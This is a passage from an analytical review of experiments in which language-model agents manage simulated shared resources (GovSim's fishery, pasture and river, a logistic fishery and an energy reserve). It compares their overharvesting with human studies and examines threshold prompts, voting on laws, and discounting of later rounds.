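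The guided threshold test gives the suggestion more support. Here 11 of the 14 models did worse in the pasture than in the fishery, but the number of variables is not the only difference, because only the fishery question includes a reminder that the population doubles. The river question also includes the reminder, and 10 models still scored lower there than in the fishery, some by only a point or two. A second variable may therefore make it harder to work backwards to a safe harvest, even if it does not make it harder to work forwards.

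The scenarios also describe restraint differently. A fisherman shows restraint by leaving fish in the water, while a shepherd does so by keeping flocks at home. That looks like an expense, because he earns $1,000 for each flock on the pasture by not having to buy its food. This could encourage a model to send more sheep even if its estimate of the grass stayed the same. Piatti and colleagues did not test this. A simple test could isolate the second variable by keeping the fishery text but asking each fisherman how many boats to send, with every boat catching one ton.

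Whatever the cause, the doubling can turn a modest difference in harvests into a large difference in survival. GPT-4o's fishery groups took about 30 tons a month, 20 below the full-lake limit, so an agent could exceed its share by several tons without harming the stock. A group that fishes closer to the limit lacks that margin. The gap of several months in survival time between scenarios therefore does not necessarily mean that GPT-4o understood the pasture much less well than the fishery.

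### When agents have to learn the growth rate

GovSim's instructions state how the resource regrows, but in real fisheries people have to estimate it. Learning from experience is also difficult because a large catch brings an immediate benefit and the damage appears later. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues built a commons closer to this situation in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026). Their agents see the current stock and the results of recent harvests, but they receive no payoff function and have to infer the consequences of their actions. They can also punish one another and vote on a shared norm.

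The resource follows logistic growth, a standard model in fisheries economics. If R is the stock left after the harvest, the next stock is

R + rR(1 − R/K)

where K is the most the environment can hold and r is the growth rate. Regrowth is small when few fish remain, largest when the stock is at half of K, and zero when it is full. Gupta and colleagues compared a harsh environment, with r = 0.2, and a rich one, with r = 0.6. The largest sustainable harvest is rK/4, which is 5% of capacity per round in the harsh environment and 15% in the rich one. In GovSim it is 50%.

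This fishery is more forgiving than GovSim's in one respect, because an agent chooses how much effort to put in, and the same effort catches fewer fish as the stock declines. In the harsh environment, the best long-run policy removes about 9% of the stock each round, and removing a constant share drives the stock towards zero only if that share exceeds about 17%. A group that removes 12% ends up with a smaller stock and a lower income, but the effect of its mistake does not keep doubling. But each agent must also consume a fixed amount every round and starves if its savings run out, so taking too little can also be fatal.

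Seven language models ran for up to 50 rounds, with 10 trials per condition. The agents started with altruistic norms, selfish norms or a mixture. In the harsh environment, the smaller models overused the resource early and collapsed, whichever norms they started with. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 often came close to the 50-round limit and lasted significantly longer than every other model. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 levelled off at around 30 rounds.

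The norms the agents proposed suggest one reason. DeepSeek-R1's agents adjusted their target effort early and cautiously raised it again after round 40, while GPT-4o's left theirs almost unchanged. An agent can learn how fast a stock regrows only by varying its harvest and watching the result. GPT-4o's agents did little of this and settled for harvests well below what the resource could support.

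Some smaller models in the rich environment lasted longer when they started out selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. Agents that had learned the growth rate should have moved away from an unsuitable starting norm. However, the effect of the starting norm was small, and Gupta and colleagues did not measure the agents' estimates of the growth rate. They also counted a run as over when the first agent starved, even if plenty of fish remained. The results show that the models differ in how well they adapt, but not whether poor adaptation comes from misjudging regrowth or from a cautious or generous disposition.

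Letting agents see and imitate successful peers did not reliably help. Groups that could do this but had no shared norm survived 17.6 rounds on average, hardly longer than the 16.2 rounds of groups with neither imitation nor a norm. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may copy short-term winners, and in a shrinking fishery those can be the agents doing the most damage.

In *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009) measured more directly how much knowing the growth rule helps people. They gave each of 121 subjects sole control of a resource with logistic growth and 100 chances to harvest it. Some subjects had an on-screen calculator that showed the next stock for any harvest they considered. Some saw the exact stock, and others saw a figure that could be off by up to 25% in either direction. The table lists the average share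 of the maximum possible harvest that each group collected.

| | Exact stock | Inexact stock |
|---|---|---|
| With growth calculator | 87% | 73% |
| Without growth calculator | 66% | 40% |

The subjects who saw the exact stock but lacked the calculator collected 66% of the maximum, though they had enough information to do much better. Hey and colleagues programmed a simple search for the same situation that reduces the stock by 10% at a time while regrowth keeps rising, then steps back and continues with steps half as large. It came close to the best stock level within nine rounds and collected 98.6% of the maximum, so most of the subjects' loss came from how they used their experience.

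But not knowing the growth rule did not make these subjects overharvest. Of the 30 subjects who had neither the calculator nor an exact stock figure, 27 kept the stock above its most productive level for most of the experiment. Across all conditions, 17% of subjects took only minimal amounts, possibly because they believed that a larger stock always grows faster. Kate's proposal in the GPT-4 fishery contains the same mistake. Because uncertainty about regrowth can also make harvesters too cautious, it cannot by itself explain why so many GovSim groups emptied the lake in the first month.

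### Over-harvesting without a rival

People sometimes ruin a resource that they have to themselves. Moxnes (1996), in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, asked 48 subjects to set reindeer quotas for a Norwegian district where earlier herds had overgrazed the lichen. Each subject managed the district alone for 12 simulated years and tried to maximize long-run income. Subjects had no reason to fear losing the lichen to others, yet all 48 over-exploited it. On average they earned 29% of what the best policy would have yielded, and half earned less than 10%.

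Moxnes gave half of the subjects exact figures for how much lichen regrows at each stock level. Those subjects earned an average of 509 million kroner, compared with 175 million for the others. An explanation of how the lichen system works, without the exact figures, had no significant effect. Even with the figures, most people could not work out a good policy, and average earnings were only 43% of the maximum.

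Moxnes attributes the failures mainly to static mental models. Someone with such a model assumes that each herd size corresponds to a given amount of lichen, so they expect a modest cut in the herd to bring a modest recovery. But if the herd still eats more than regrows, the lichen keeps shrinking after the cut. The more successful subjects reduced their quotas in response to falling lichen, with a delay of about a year and a half.

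A delay of this kind would be dangerous in GovSim's lake too. Suppose the fishermen take 60 tons in the first month, realize their mistake and from then on take half of the previous month's stock. They cut their catch to 50, then 40, 30 and 20 tons, but the stock falls from 100 to 80, 60, 40 and 20, and the fifth catch empties the lake. Each reduced catch would have been sustainable only with the previous month's stock.

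Hey and colleagues' subjects may have avoided this because they began with a full stock, where harvesting initially increases regrowth. Moxnes's subjects in the reindeer experiment inherited a depleted stock and had to cut quotas sharply at once. But people can overharvest even when they start with a full stock. In Moxnes's (1998) *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, each managed an unfished stock as sole owner. They built fleets 60% larger than they needed and reduced the fish to 15% below the best level. The failure was milder than the one in the reindeer experiment, and it arose partly from decisions about how much to invest in boats, which GovSim's agents do not make.

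Groups of people do badly as well. In *Behavioral patterns behind the demise of the commons*, 16 Chinese and 15 Spanish groups harvested a virtual forest. Only one group from each country settled at the largest sustainable harvest. All the others took too much, and about half had pushed the forest past the point of recovery or were heading there. Because these players also had rivals, the result alone cannot show how much of the damage came from misjudging how the forest regrows.

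Misjudging regrowth may begin with a simpler difficulty, which is working out how a total changes from what flows in and out. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed 173 students in a graduate course at MIT a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute. All the students had studied calculus. Almost all could read off when the most people entered (96%) and left (95%), but only 44% could tell when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

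The store is fullest in minute 13, when departures overtake arrivals. The most common wrong answer, from 29% of the students, was minute 8, when arrivals exceed departures by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a stock follows the same pattern as the flows into and out of it. The errors persisted in further experiments with simpler displays, familiar settings and better incentives.

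The heuristic would suggest that a steady catch from the lake produces a steady stock. A fisherman who reasoned this way could join the others in taking a combined 51 tons a month and expect the lake to stay nearly full. The lake is also harder to predict than the store, because the number of fish born depends on how many remain, whereas the graph shows how many customers arrive.

Language models do not necessarily fail for the same reason. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo both scored 100% on Piatti and colleagues' prediction test in the fishery, but GPT-4's fishery groups lasted only 5.2 months on average. In the pasture, the one published GPT-4 score on the test, which could belong to either model, was also 100%. Neither model's groups survived beyond the second month there, so the model that earned that score could calculate one month's regrowth perfectly, yet its groups destroyed the pasture.

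Such a model might still go wrong over several months, because errors double each month. One could test this by asking how much fish a lake that starts full will hold at the start of month six if the group takes 51 tons every month. The correct answer is 38 tons. A model that relied on the correlation heuristic would answer about 100, and one that extended the first month's loss in a straight line would answer 90.

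## What changes when agents are told the threshold

Researchers can test whether ignorance causes collapse by telling agents how many fish they can safely take from the lake and running the simulation again. If ignorance was the cause, the group should stop emptying the lake. If it empties the lake anyway, the agents either misread the figure or had some other reason to overfish.

Success is harder to interpret. A group of agents that survives when told the threshold may already have been able to calculate it and only needed a reminder to think about next month's stock.

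### The sentence in each agent's memory

Piatti and colleagues ran this experiment to test universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Earlier work in moral psychology had found that this question shapes people's judgements in social dilemmas.

A sentence in the agents' memory gave them the threshold, updated each month, so they did not have to work it out themselves. In the fishery it reads "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month", with the current figure in place of F. As in the harvest test, F is almost certainly each agent's equal share, not the group's total, because the printed sentence for the river uses the figure 10.

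Even when told the threshold, an agent that expects the others to take little could safely exceed it, and one that cares only about this month's income has no reason to respect it. The sentence giving the threshold does not mention that the other four agents have also received it, and it covers only one month ahead, unlike prompts to weigh later consequences.

It also gives no help with recovery, because agents who each take the stated figure keep a depleted lake at its current level.

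### Large average gains, uneven results

Piatti and colleagues tested 14 models with the sentence, leaving out Claude-3 Opus because of its cost. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o already lasted all 12 months in the fishery without it, so the averages exclude those two cases. In the remaining 40 combinations of model and scenario, survival time rose by an average of 4 months, each agent's total gain by 29 units and efficiency by 24 percentage points.

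Few combinations were close to the average gain. Groups that had previously failed at least once survived all five runs in ten combinations, while survival time did not change in eight others. The gain in survival time was larger in the fishery (about 6 months) than in the pasture (3.8) or the pollution version (3.1).

The table gives mean survival time in months, first without the sentence and then with it. It leaves out the three Llama-2 models. The published universalization results label one row GPT-4, but the improvements in that row match GPT-4-turbo's default scores, so the table labels it GPT-4-turbo.

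| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 10.4 | 5.8 → 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| Qwen-72B | 3.4 → 10.6 | 1.0 → 4.2 | 1.0 → 1.8 |
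| Claude-3 Sonnet | 2.0 → 6.6 | 1.0 → 6.6 | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.6 | 1.0 → 2.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 → 4.4 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

When told the threshold, GPT-4o and Qwen-110B survived every run in all three scenarios. Qwen-110B's earlier failures in the pasture plausibly happened because it could not reliably calculate the threshold, as it had solved only 13% of the guided threshold problems there. The same explanation fits Claude-3 Haiku, which had found the largest safe number of flocks in none of the pasture problems. Its groups lasted 10.4 months when given the number, compared with one month without it.

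Llama-3-70B could already calculate the threshold almost perfectly when asked, yet telling its groups the threshold increased their survival from one month to 12 in the fishery and on the river. The added sentence must have helped in some way other than making up for an inability to calculate the threshold. Perhaps it prompted the model to consider the threshold at all before choosing a harvest.

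In the pasture, the same model's groups still collapsed in the first month of every run, but equality fell from 92% to 67%. If four shepherds had sent 10 flocks each and the fifth had used the remaining 60 hectares, equality would have been 60%. If three had sent 10 each and the other two had split the remaining 70 hectares equally, it would have been 70%. So most of the agents may have kept to the limit while one or two ignored it, though other splits could produce the same score. Survival time can't show whether this happened, because a group in which nobody held back would also collapse in the first month.

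The wording may have contributed to the failures. The printed pasture sentence gives the number of flocks and then adds "consuming 10 hectares of grass", which a model could take as a limit for the whole group. The river sentence sets its limit in widgets, although the owners choose how many pallets of widgets to make. GPT-4o and Qwen-110B still succeeded in both settings, and Llama-3-70B succeeded in the river setting. But these flaws make it harder to conclude that a model that failed in these settings understood the limit and rejected it.

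### The rerun of the fishery

Curvo and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with three runs per setup. They used only the fishery, partly because they believed the original study had not tried universalization in the other scenarios. Their results therefore confirm the effect in the scenario where it was already largest, but they did not examine the failures in the pasture and on the river.

| Model | Survival time (months) | Total gain per agent (tons) |
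|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 → 12.0 | 20.0 → 120.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 → 12.0 | 29.3 → 88.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 → 12.0 | 23.3 → 74.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 → 12.0 | 23.0 → 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 → 7.7 | 26.3 → 60.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 → 6.7 | 27.3 → 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 → 2.3 | 24.7 → 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 71.3 → 115.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 119.4 → 120.0 |

Runs with the two smaller Llama-2 models collapsed in the first month with or without the sentence, as they had in most of the original tests. The paper's text describes Qwen2.5-7B as doing worse with the sentence, but its tables show the improvement given here.

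GPT-4o-mini changed the most. Its agents had emptied the lake in the first month, but when given the sentence stating the threshold, each took exactly 10 tons a month for a year. They were evidently willing to keep to a limit, and in mixed groups they also accepted one that another model proposed, if the lake survived the first harvest. The sentence gives them the limit before that harvest, when they have not yet been able to talk.

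GPT-4o was already preserving the lake, but it caught far less than it safely could have. The sentence stating the threshold raised its gain by about 45 tons per agent in both studies. A moral appeal should not normally make a cautious fisherman catch more, but a threshold can, because it also shows how much is safe to catch.

### Separating the number from the moral question

Piatti and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for universalization. But the sentence they give agents combines three things: the thought of everyone acting alike, a warning about next month, and a correct figure that the agent would otherwise have to calculate. They compared agents given all three with agents given none. *Theory of Scene* leaves the sentence out of its own GovSim runs for a related reason, which is that it would supply agents with the reasoning a coordination method is supposed to produce.

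Silverio et al. reproduced the experiment with recent small open models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and versions of DeepSeek-R1, and confirmed that the original sentence improves results. After further analysis, they attributed most of the improvement to its numerical instructions rather than the principle of universalization. They then tried a wider set of social reasoning prompts, and those with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

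This fits GPT-4o's larger catches and is what we would expect, because an agent that asks what would happen if everyone took 15 tons still has to calculate the answer. If it can't, asking the moral question doesn't help. Claude-3 Haiku never found the safe number of flocks, so it would probably gain little from the question alone. Llama-3-70B might gain a lot, because it could work out the answer once it asked. Giving both models the question without the threshold would test this.

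The ethical wording may still have some effect. In *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, Samoylenko studied agents that share limited computing resources, prompting some to maximize their own payoff and others to consider what would happen if everyone relevant followed the same rule. The models could reproduce this Kantian reasoning to some extent, and in some cases weaker models appeared to do better than stronger ones. The results also depended on how the prompt described the Kantian agent, so an ethical prompt may fail because of its particular wording.

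The agents' success when given numbers also does not prove that they understand them. GPT-4o-mini may have worked out why 10 tons is safe, or it may have adopted the only specific catch in its memory. Researchers could test this by putting a false figure in the sentence, such as 14 tons per agent on a full lake of 100 tons. Five catches of 14 would leave 30 tons, which would double to only 60. An agent that checked the claim would refuse to catch that much, while one that merely followed the number would help deplete the lake.

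### When the safe harvest cannot feed everyone

In all of these experiments, an agent that keeps to the limit can expect a good income as long as the others do the same. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, by Gregory Rehm of Meta, examines a harder case using GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's version of the fishery, in which each of the five agents needs 7 tons a round to survive. An agent that catches less must draw on its savings, and if those run out it leaves the game permanently.

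After each harvest, the agents discuss what to do and may propose laws written as short Python programs. A law can cap catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or expel a member. The simulation first runs each law on a copy of the current situation. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again every round.

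Rehm compared groups that could make laws with groups that could only talk, in three resource regimes. He ran eight models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral families five times each in every condition, for 40 runs per condition. The last two columns show how often a group reached round 12 without anyone starving. Expelling a member does not count as starvation.

| Regime | Lake capacity | Sustainable harvest (five agents need 35) | Without laws | With laws |
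|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1, standard | 100 tons | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| G2, duress | falls to 65 | falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| G3, fatal | falls to 56 | falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to help when there is enough fish, though the difference in G1 is not statistically significant after correcting for the study's six comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved most. Without laws, its groups overfished in every round and lasted an average of 2.6 rounds, compared with 10.4 with laws. Catch caps were the most common proposal across the three regimes. Like the universalization sentence, a cap gives everyone a figure, but it also binds agents who would rather ignore it.

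In G3, knowing the threshold does not solve the problem. Once the lake's capacity has fallen to 56 tons, each of the five agents' equal share of the sustainable harvest is 5.6 tons, so agents who kept to it would all fall short of the 7 tons they need. If each takes 7 instead, the lake drops from 56 tons to 42 and then to 14, and the third harvest empties it.

GPT-5.4 Mini's groups seem to have done much the same. In G1 they collected exactly 70% of the sustainable harvest, which is 7 tons per agent per round. In G3 they lasted seven rounds in every run, with or without laws, and their total catch was close to what six rounds at 35 tons plus a small remainder would give. They apparently kept taking what they needed until the fish ran out.

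The lake can support four agents at 7 tons each. Unless the group has resources from elsewhere, someone must leave or starve.

### The laws that agents wrote and rejected

The agents did propose expulsion as a solution. Across all three regimes, nearly 17% of the 2,171 valid proposals in the ordinary governed runs would have expelled members named on the ballot. Voters passed only 1.6% of those expulsions, compared with 35.4% of catch caps.

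Rehm concludes that groups in G3 failed largely because they voted down laws that would have saved them, but many of the bills they rejected may have been harsher than necessary. Of the 118 expulsion bills in G3 that named their victims, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once. When the lake is full, a G3 group needs to expel only one, so voters had reason to reject many of these bills unless overfishing had already reduced the stock. Only one of the 91 passed. The agent that wrote it proposed to expel four agents, including itself, and three of those four voted for it. That run was the only one in G3 to reach the last round without starvation.

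Removing the vote did not solve the problem either. When Rehm gave one agent the power to enact laws alone, every expulsion bill took effect, but only 15% of runs ended without starvation. Two other changes each raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. One allowed the models extended reasoning before they proposed laws and voted, and all 11 successful groups survived by reducing their membership. The other gave the group a treasury of 100 units, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members by redistributing it.

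Extended reasoning did not help every model. Qwen 3.5 Flash's groups lasted 10.4 rounds on average without it and 2.8 with it. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that the models generally knew too little and only needed time to calculate.

To see what voters were objecting to, Rehm took a law from one of the G3 runs and varied when it would expel someone. Voters approved it on 8.3% of ballots when the preview named an agent who would leave at once, and on 54.7% when the expulsion came later and the preview did not show it. Even then, most voters knew about the removal. Two-thirds of those who saw the usual summary mentioned it in their reasons, as did 80% of those who saw only the program code. Adding a line that named the future victim lowered approval to 32.6%.

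More information can make agents less willing to accept a law that the group needs, but explaining the resource shortage had little effect either way. That explanation is the closest equivalent here to telling agents the threshold. Rehm tested it in a separate experiment with 5,760 ballots on a law to expel one named agent, adding various short notes to an otherwise unchanged prompt. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own expulsion on 34% of ballots without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note telling them to act in their own interest.

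This reverses the pattern in Silverio et al., where numbers worked better than ethical prompts. In the ordinary fishery, all five agents benefit from a shared limit, so telling them the limit can help a group that cannot calculate it or has not thought to. It cannot stop an agent that understands the limit and prefers to exceed it, and in G3 the group must still decide who will bear the loss.

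## Giving too little weight to later rounds

An agent that knows the safe harvest can still gain by taking more if it values this month's income sufficiently more than later income. How much more it must value this month's income depends on how much the other agents take and how long the fishing can last.

### How patient a selfish agent must be

While the other four fishermen take 10 tons each, the fifth can empty a full lake for 60 tons or keep taking 10 tons a month. With a discount factor of δ and no set end to the fishing, the steady catch is worth

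10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

This equals or exceeds 60 when δ is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. Even an agent that discounts the future heavily can meet this threshold. With a discount factor of 5/6 a month, it values 10 tons caught a year from now at only about 1.1 tons today, yet it still has a selfish reason to fish steadily. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would empty the lake, but this would reflect its preferences and not a mistake.

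Taking somewhat more than 10 tons is no better than either extreme. If the fifth agent takes 40 tons, the remaining 20 double to 40, and the other four agents take all 40 the next month. The fifth agent loses its future catch and has also left 20 tons that it could have taken.

Agents need more patience in larger groups. If N agents each take an equal share of the threshold, an agent that empties the lake gets N + 1 times its usual share, so steady fishing is worthwhile only if δ is at least N/(N + 1). For 20 agents, that is about 0.95. For a single owner, it is 1/2, because every ton left in the lake doubles by next month.

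With a discount factor between 1/2 and 5/6, five selfish agents would all be better off fishing steadily than dividing up the whole lake now, but each could do better still by emptying it while the others hold back. Above 5/6, a selfish agent has a reason to overfish only if it expects the others to do so.

Some agents may count a fixed number of months equally and ignore the rest. If such an agent compares only taking 10 tons a month with taking all 60 tons now, it has to count at least seven months for steady fishing to yield more. But it could also take 10 tons this month and 60 the next. That yields 70 tons, so even an agent that counts only two months should wait to empty the lake. Next month it faces the same choice and should wait again. An agent with a short planning horizon can therefore preserve the lake, as long as it trusts the others to leave it something to take later.

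### When the agents know the last month

If the agents know when fishing ends, steady fishing for the remaining n months yields 10n tons. With fewer than six months left, that is less than emptying the lake now would yield. An agent that fully trusts the others should still wait until the last month to empty it, because each month of waiting adds 10 tons.

But the other agents can make the same plan. If all five try to empty the lake in the last month, each gets about 20 tons. An agent that foresees this can take 60 tons one month earlier, instead of 10 that month and 20 in the last. If everyone foresees that too, the same comparison applies one month earlier, and so on back to the first month. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

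Making the end date uncertain avoids the problem. If each month is followed by another with probability p, then p works like a discount factor, and steady fishing is in a selfish agent's interest when p is at least 5/6. The agent then expects at least six months of fishing, counting the current one.

Piatti and colleagues mention only "many months" in GovSim's fishery instructions, so the agents do not know which month is the last. The instructions also give them no reason to discount later income. If "many" means more than six, a fisherman who expects the others to take 10 tons each should also take 10. A model could still assume that the simulation will end soon, but the instructions do not state this. Even an agent that knew the real end date would have had twelve months of fishing ahead of it in the first month.

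In the rerun, GPT-4o-mini's agents each took exactly 20 tons, an equal share of the whole lake. An impatient agent that expected restraint from its neighbours would ask for 60 tons instead. Equal shares would be a fair way to divide a lake that had only one month left. The agents may have ignored later months, or they may not have considered that the remaining fish would breed.

### An energy reserve shared by four agents

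Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tried to measure agents' patience by comparing them with computed strategies that each give later rounds a different weight. Their commons is a store of electricity shared by four agents. Each agent has a daytime surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) but needs 10 kWh at night, so it is 2.75 kWh short. Together the agents need 11 kWh from the store every night.

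During the day, each agent decides how much of its surplus to store in its own battery and how much to give to the reserve. At night, it can cut its demand by up to 3 kWh and request energy from the reserve. If total requests exceed the reserve, each agent receives the same fraction of its request. Agents buy any energy they still need from the electricity grid at a high price.

The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts at 30 kWh. It follows logistic growth, as in Gupta and colleagues' fishery. Heavy use and deep discharge also reduce its capacity.

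The researchers kept the nightly demand at 11 kWh and changed only the growth rate. Peak regrowth was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round, which made demand 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak regrowth. In the scarcest case, the group was 1.83 kWh short each night. Each agent could have covered its share by switching off 0.46 kWh, about 15% of the demand it could switch off. Once the reserve is empty, it stops regrowing unless someone contributes energy, and each agent is short the full 2.75 kWh, six times that share.

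Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity supply going "for as long as the run lasts". The prompt included a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve the reserve. The agents could not talk to each other, and they saw only the current state of the reserve and their own equipment, with no record of earlier rounds. Every run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know this.

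Each run used four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each model completed ten runs in each of the four conditions and two extra ones, for 180 runs in all. One extra condition repeated the scarcest case with more reasoning effort. The other combined fast regrowth with a higher demand of 16.2 kWh a night, so demand was again 1.2 times peak regrowth.

### The reserve gap and the two benchmarks

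The main measure is the reserve gap. At the end of each night, the researchers check how far the reserve is below half of its current capacity, the level at which it regrows fastest. They divide the shortfall by that level and average the results over the 24 rounds. If half of capacity is 30 kWh and the reserve holds 15, that round counts as 0.5. A gap of zero means the reserve never ended a night below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was empty at the end of every night.

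The researchers then computed two benchmarks under the same rules. In the social-planner benchmark, one planner chooses a single policy for all four agents to maximize the group's discounted service. In the open-access benchmark, each agent maximizes its own discounted service, taking the others' policies as given, and the researchers search for a combination of policies that no agent can improve on much by changing its own. Both benchmarks count a kilowatt-hour bought from the grid as twice as bad as one switched off.

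The planner shows whether the agents could have saved the reserve, while the open-access benchmark shows whether selfish agents would have, and how patient they would have to be. Each policy fixes the fractions of what an agent could contribute, switch off and request, so the agent cannot cut back when the reserve runs low. The search for selfish policies is also approximate and could have missed a better one.

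The table gives the mean reserve gap in each condition. The last three rows are computed benchmarks with the discount factor shown.

| | Demand 0.8 × peak | 1.0 × peak | 1.1 × peak | 1.2 × peak | 1.2 × peak, more reasoning | 1.2 × peak, fast regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 | 0.630 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 | 0.630 |
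| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| Planner, 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | 0.000 |
| Open access, 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | 0.000 |
| Open access, 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 | – | 0.193 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when demand was at or below peak regrowth and ran it down when demand was higher. With demand at 1.2 times peak regrowth and ordinary reasoning effort, 29 of the 30 runs nearly emptied the reserve. This happened on average around round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. The agents hardly noticed the cost at first, because more than 93% of the electricity they had to buy from the grid was bought in the second half of the run.

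Selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.95 would have kept the reserve at a healthy level, so selfishness alone does not explain these results. With a factor of 0.90, they would have drained it about as badly as Grok did.

The difference between discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95 matters so much because the benefit of restraint comes late. If all four agents always request everything they need in the scarcest case, the reserve lasts about 14 rounds. Restraint leaves each agent 0.46 kWh short every night from the first, while depletion leaves it 2.75 kWh short every night from about the fifteenth. If the agents cover both shortfalls by switching off demand, shared restraint is better for them when 6δ¹⁴ is greater than 1, which requires a discount factor above about 0.88. A selfish agent has to be more patient, because the other three share whatever it leaves in the reserve. In the computed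 benchmark, selfish agents fully preserve the reserve at discount factors of 0.94 and above.

The benchmarks assume that the game continues forever, while the real runs ended after 24 rounds. This difference does not justify the agents' choices. Over 24 rounds, each agent would have lost about 11 kWh through shared restraint, whereas an agent loses about 27 kWh by requesting everything and then going without for the last ten rounds.

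### Impatience or a simple habit

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the agents behaved like impatient optimisers. They claim only that the reserve declined as it would if the agents had given later rounds too little weight, not that the models contain a discount factor.

A simpler rule describes Grok's behaviour just as well. Under this rule, each agent stores all its surplus in its own battery, switches nothing off and requests whatever it still needs. The published equations then give reserve gaps of about 0.36 at 1.1 times peak regrowth and 0.58 at 1.2 times, which almost match Grok's results and the open-access benchmark at 0.90. In the scarcest case, Grok's requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.11 times peak regrowth, as the rule predicts.

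The selfish agents in the 0.90 benchmark therefore seem never to hold back, so agents with lower discount factors could hardly take more. Grok's results fit a discount factor of 0.90, but they fit an agent that ignores later rounds completely just as well.

The same rule leaves no gap within 24 rounds when demand is at or below peak regrowth, so healthy reserves in those conditions do not show that Grok's agents were trying to preserve them. The agents may have followed the same habit in every condition, with the growth rate determining whether it did damage.

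GPT's agents held back a little in the scarcest case. Their early requests averaged 1.04 times peak regrowth, and their reserve lasted five or six rounds longer than Grok's. Early requests from Gemini's agents averaged 1.48 times peak regrowth, but this probably overstates how much they drained the reserve. An agent can request only what its own battery cannot cover, so Gemini's agents must have stored less of their surplus, and they may have given some of it to the reserve before drawing it out again.

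The fast-regrowth condition makes it less plausible that these two models have a fixed level of impatience. In the main scarcity conditions, GPT's gaps match those of selfish agents with a discount factor between 0.91 and 0.92, and Gemini's match those of agents with a factor between 0.90 and 0.91. With fast regrowth, both models had a gap of 0.630, while selfish agents with a factor of 0.90 had a gap of 0.193. Impatience could explain both results only if each model discounted the future much more heavily when the reserve regrows quickly.

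More reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463, a difference that could easily be chance, and Grok's hardly changed. Even with more effort, the average reserve for all three models fell below the level of fastest regrowth. The extra reasoning evidently made Gemini more careful, but the cause may be better arithmetic, longer planning or something else.

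Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a partial understanding of regrowth and failed coordination could each have produced the same decline. Their prompt makes a misunderstanding of regrowth especially likely because it describes "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full" but omits that inflow also shrinks as the reserve runs out.

The reserve starts at half of its capacity, and below that point it refills more slowly as it shrinks. An agent could reasonably conclude the opposite. It sees the inflow expected for the current round, but has no record of earlier rounds to show that inflow has been falling with the reserve. The warning about lost capacity gives it some reason for caution, but even a patient agent could drain the reserve, believing it would refill.

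Two changes to the experiment would help separate the causes. Researchers could show agents the expected regrowth at every reserve level, to remove any misunderstanding of regrowth. They could also put one agent in charge of all four households, to remove the need to coordinate. If the reserve still ran out after both changes, giving too little weight to later rounds would be a much stronger explanation.

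### Giving agents a longer forecast

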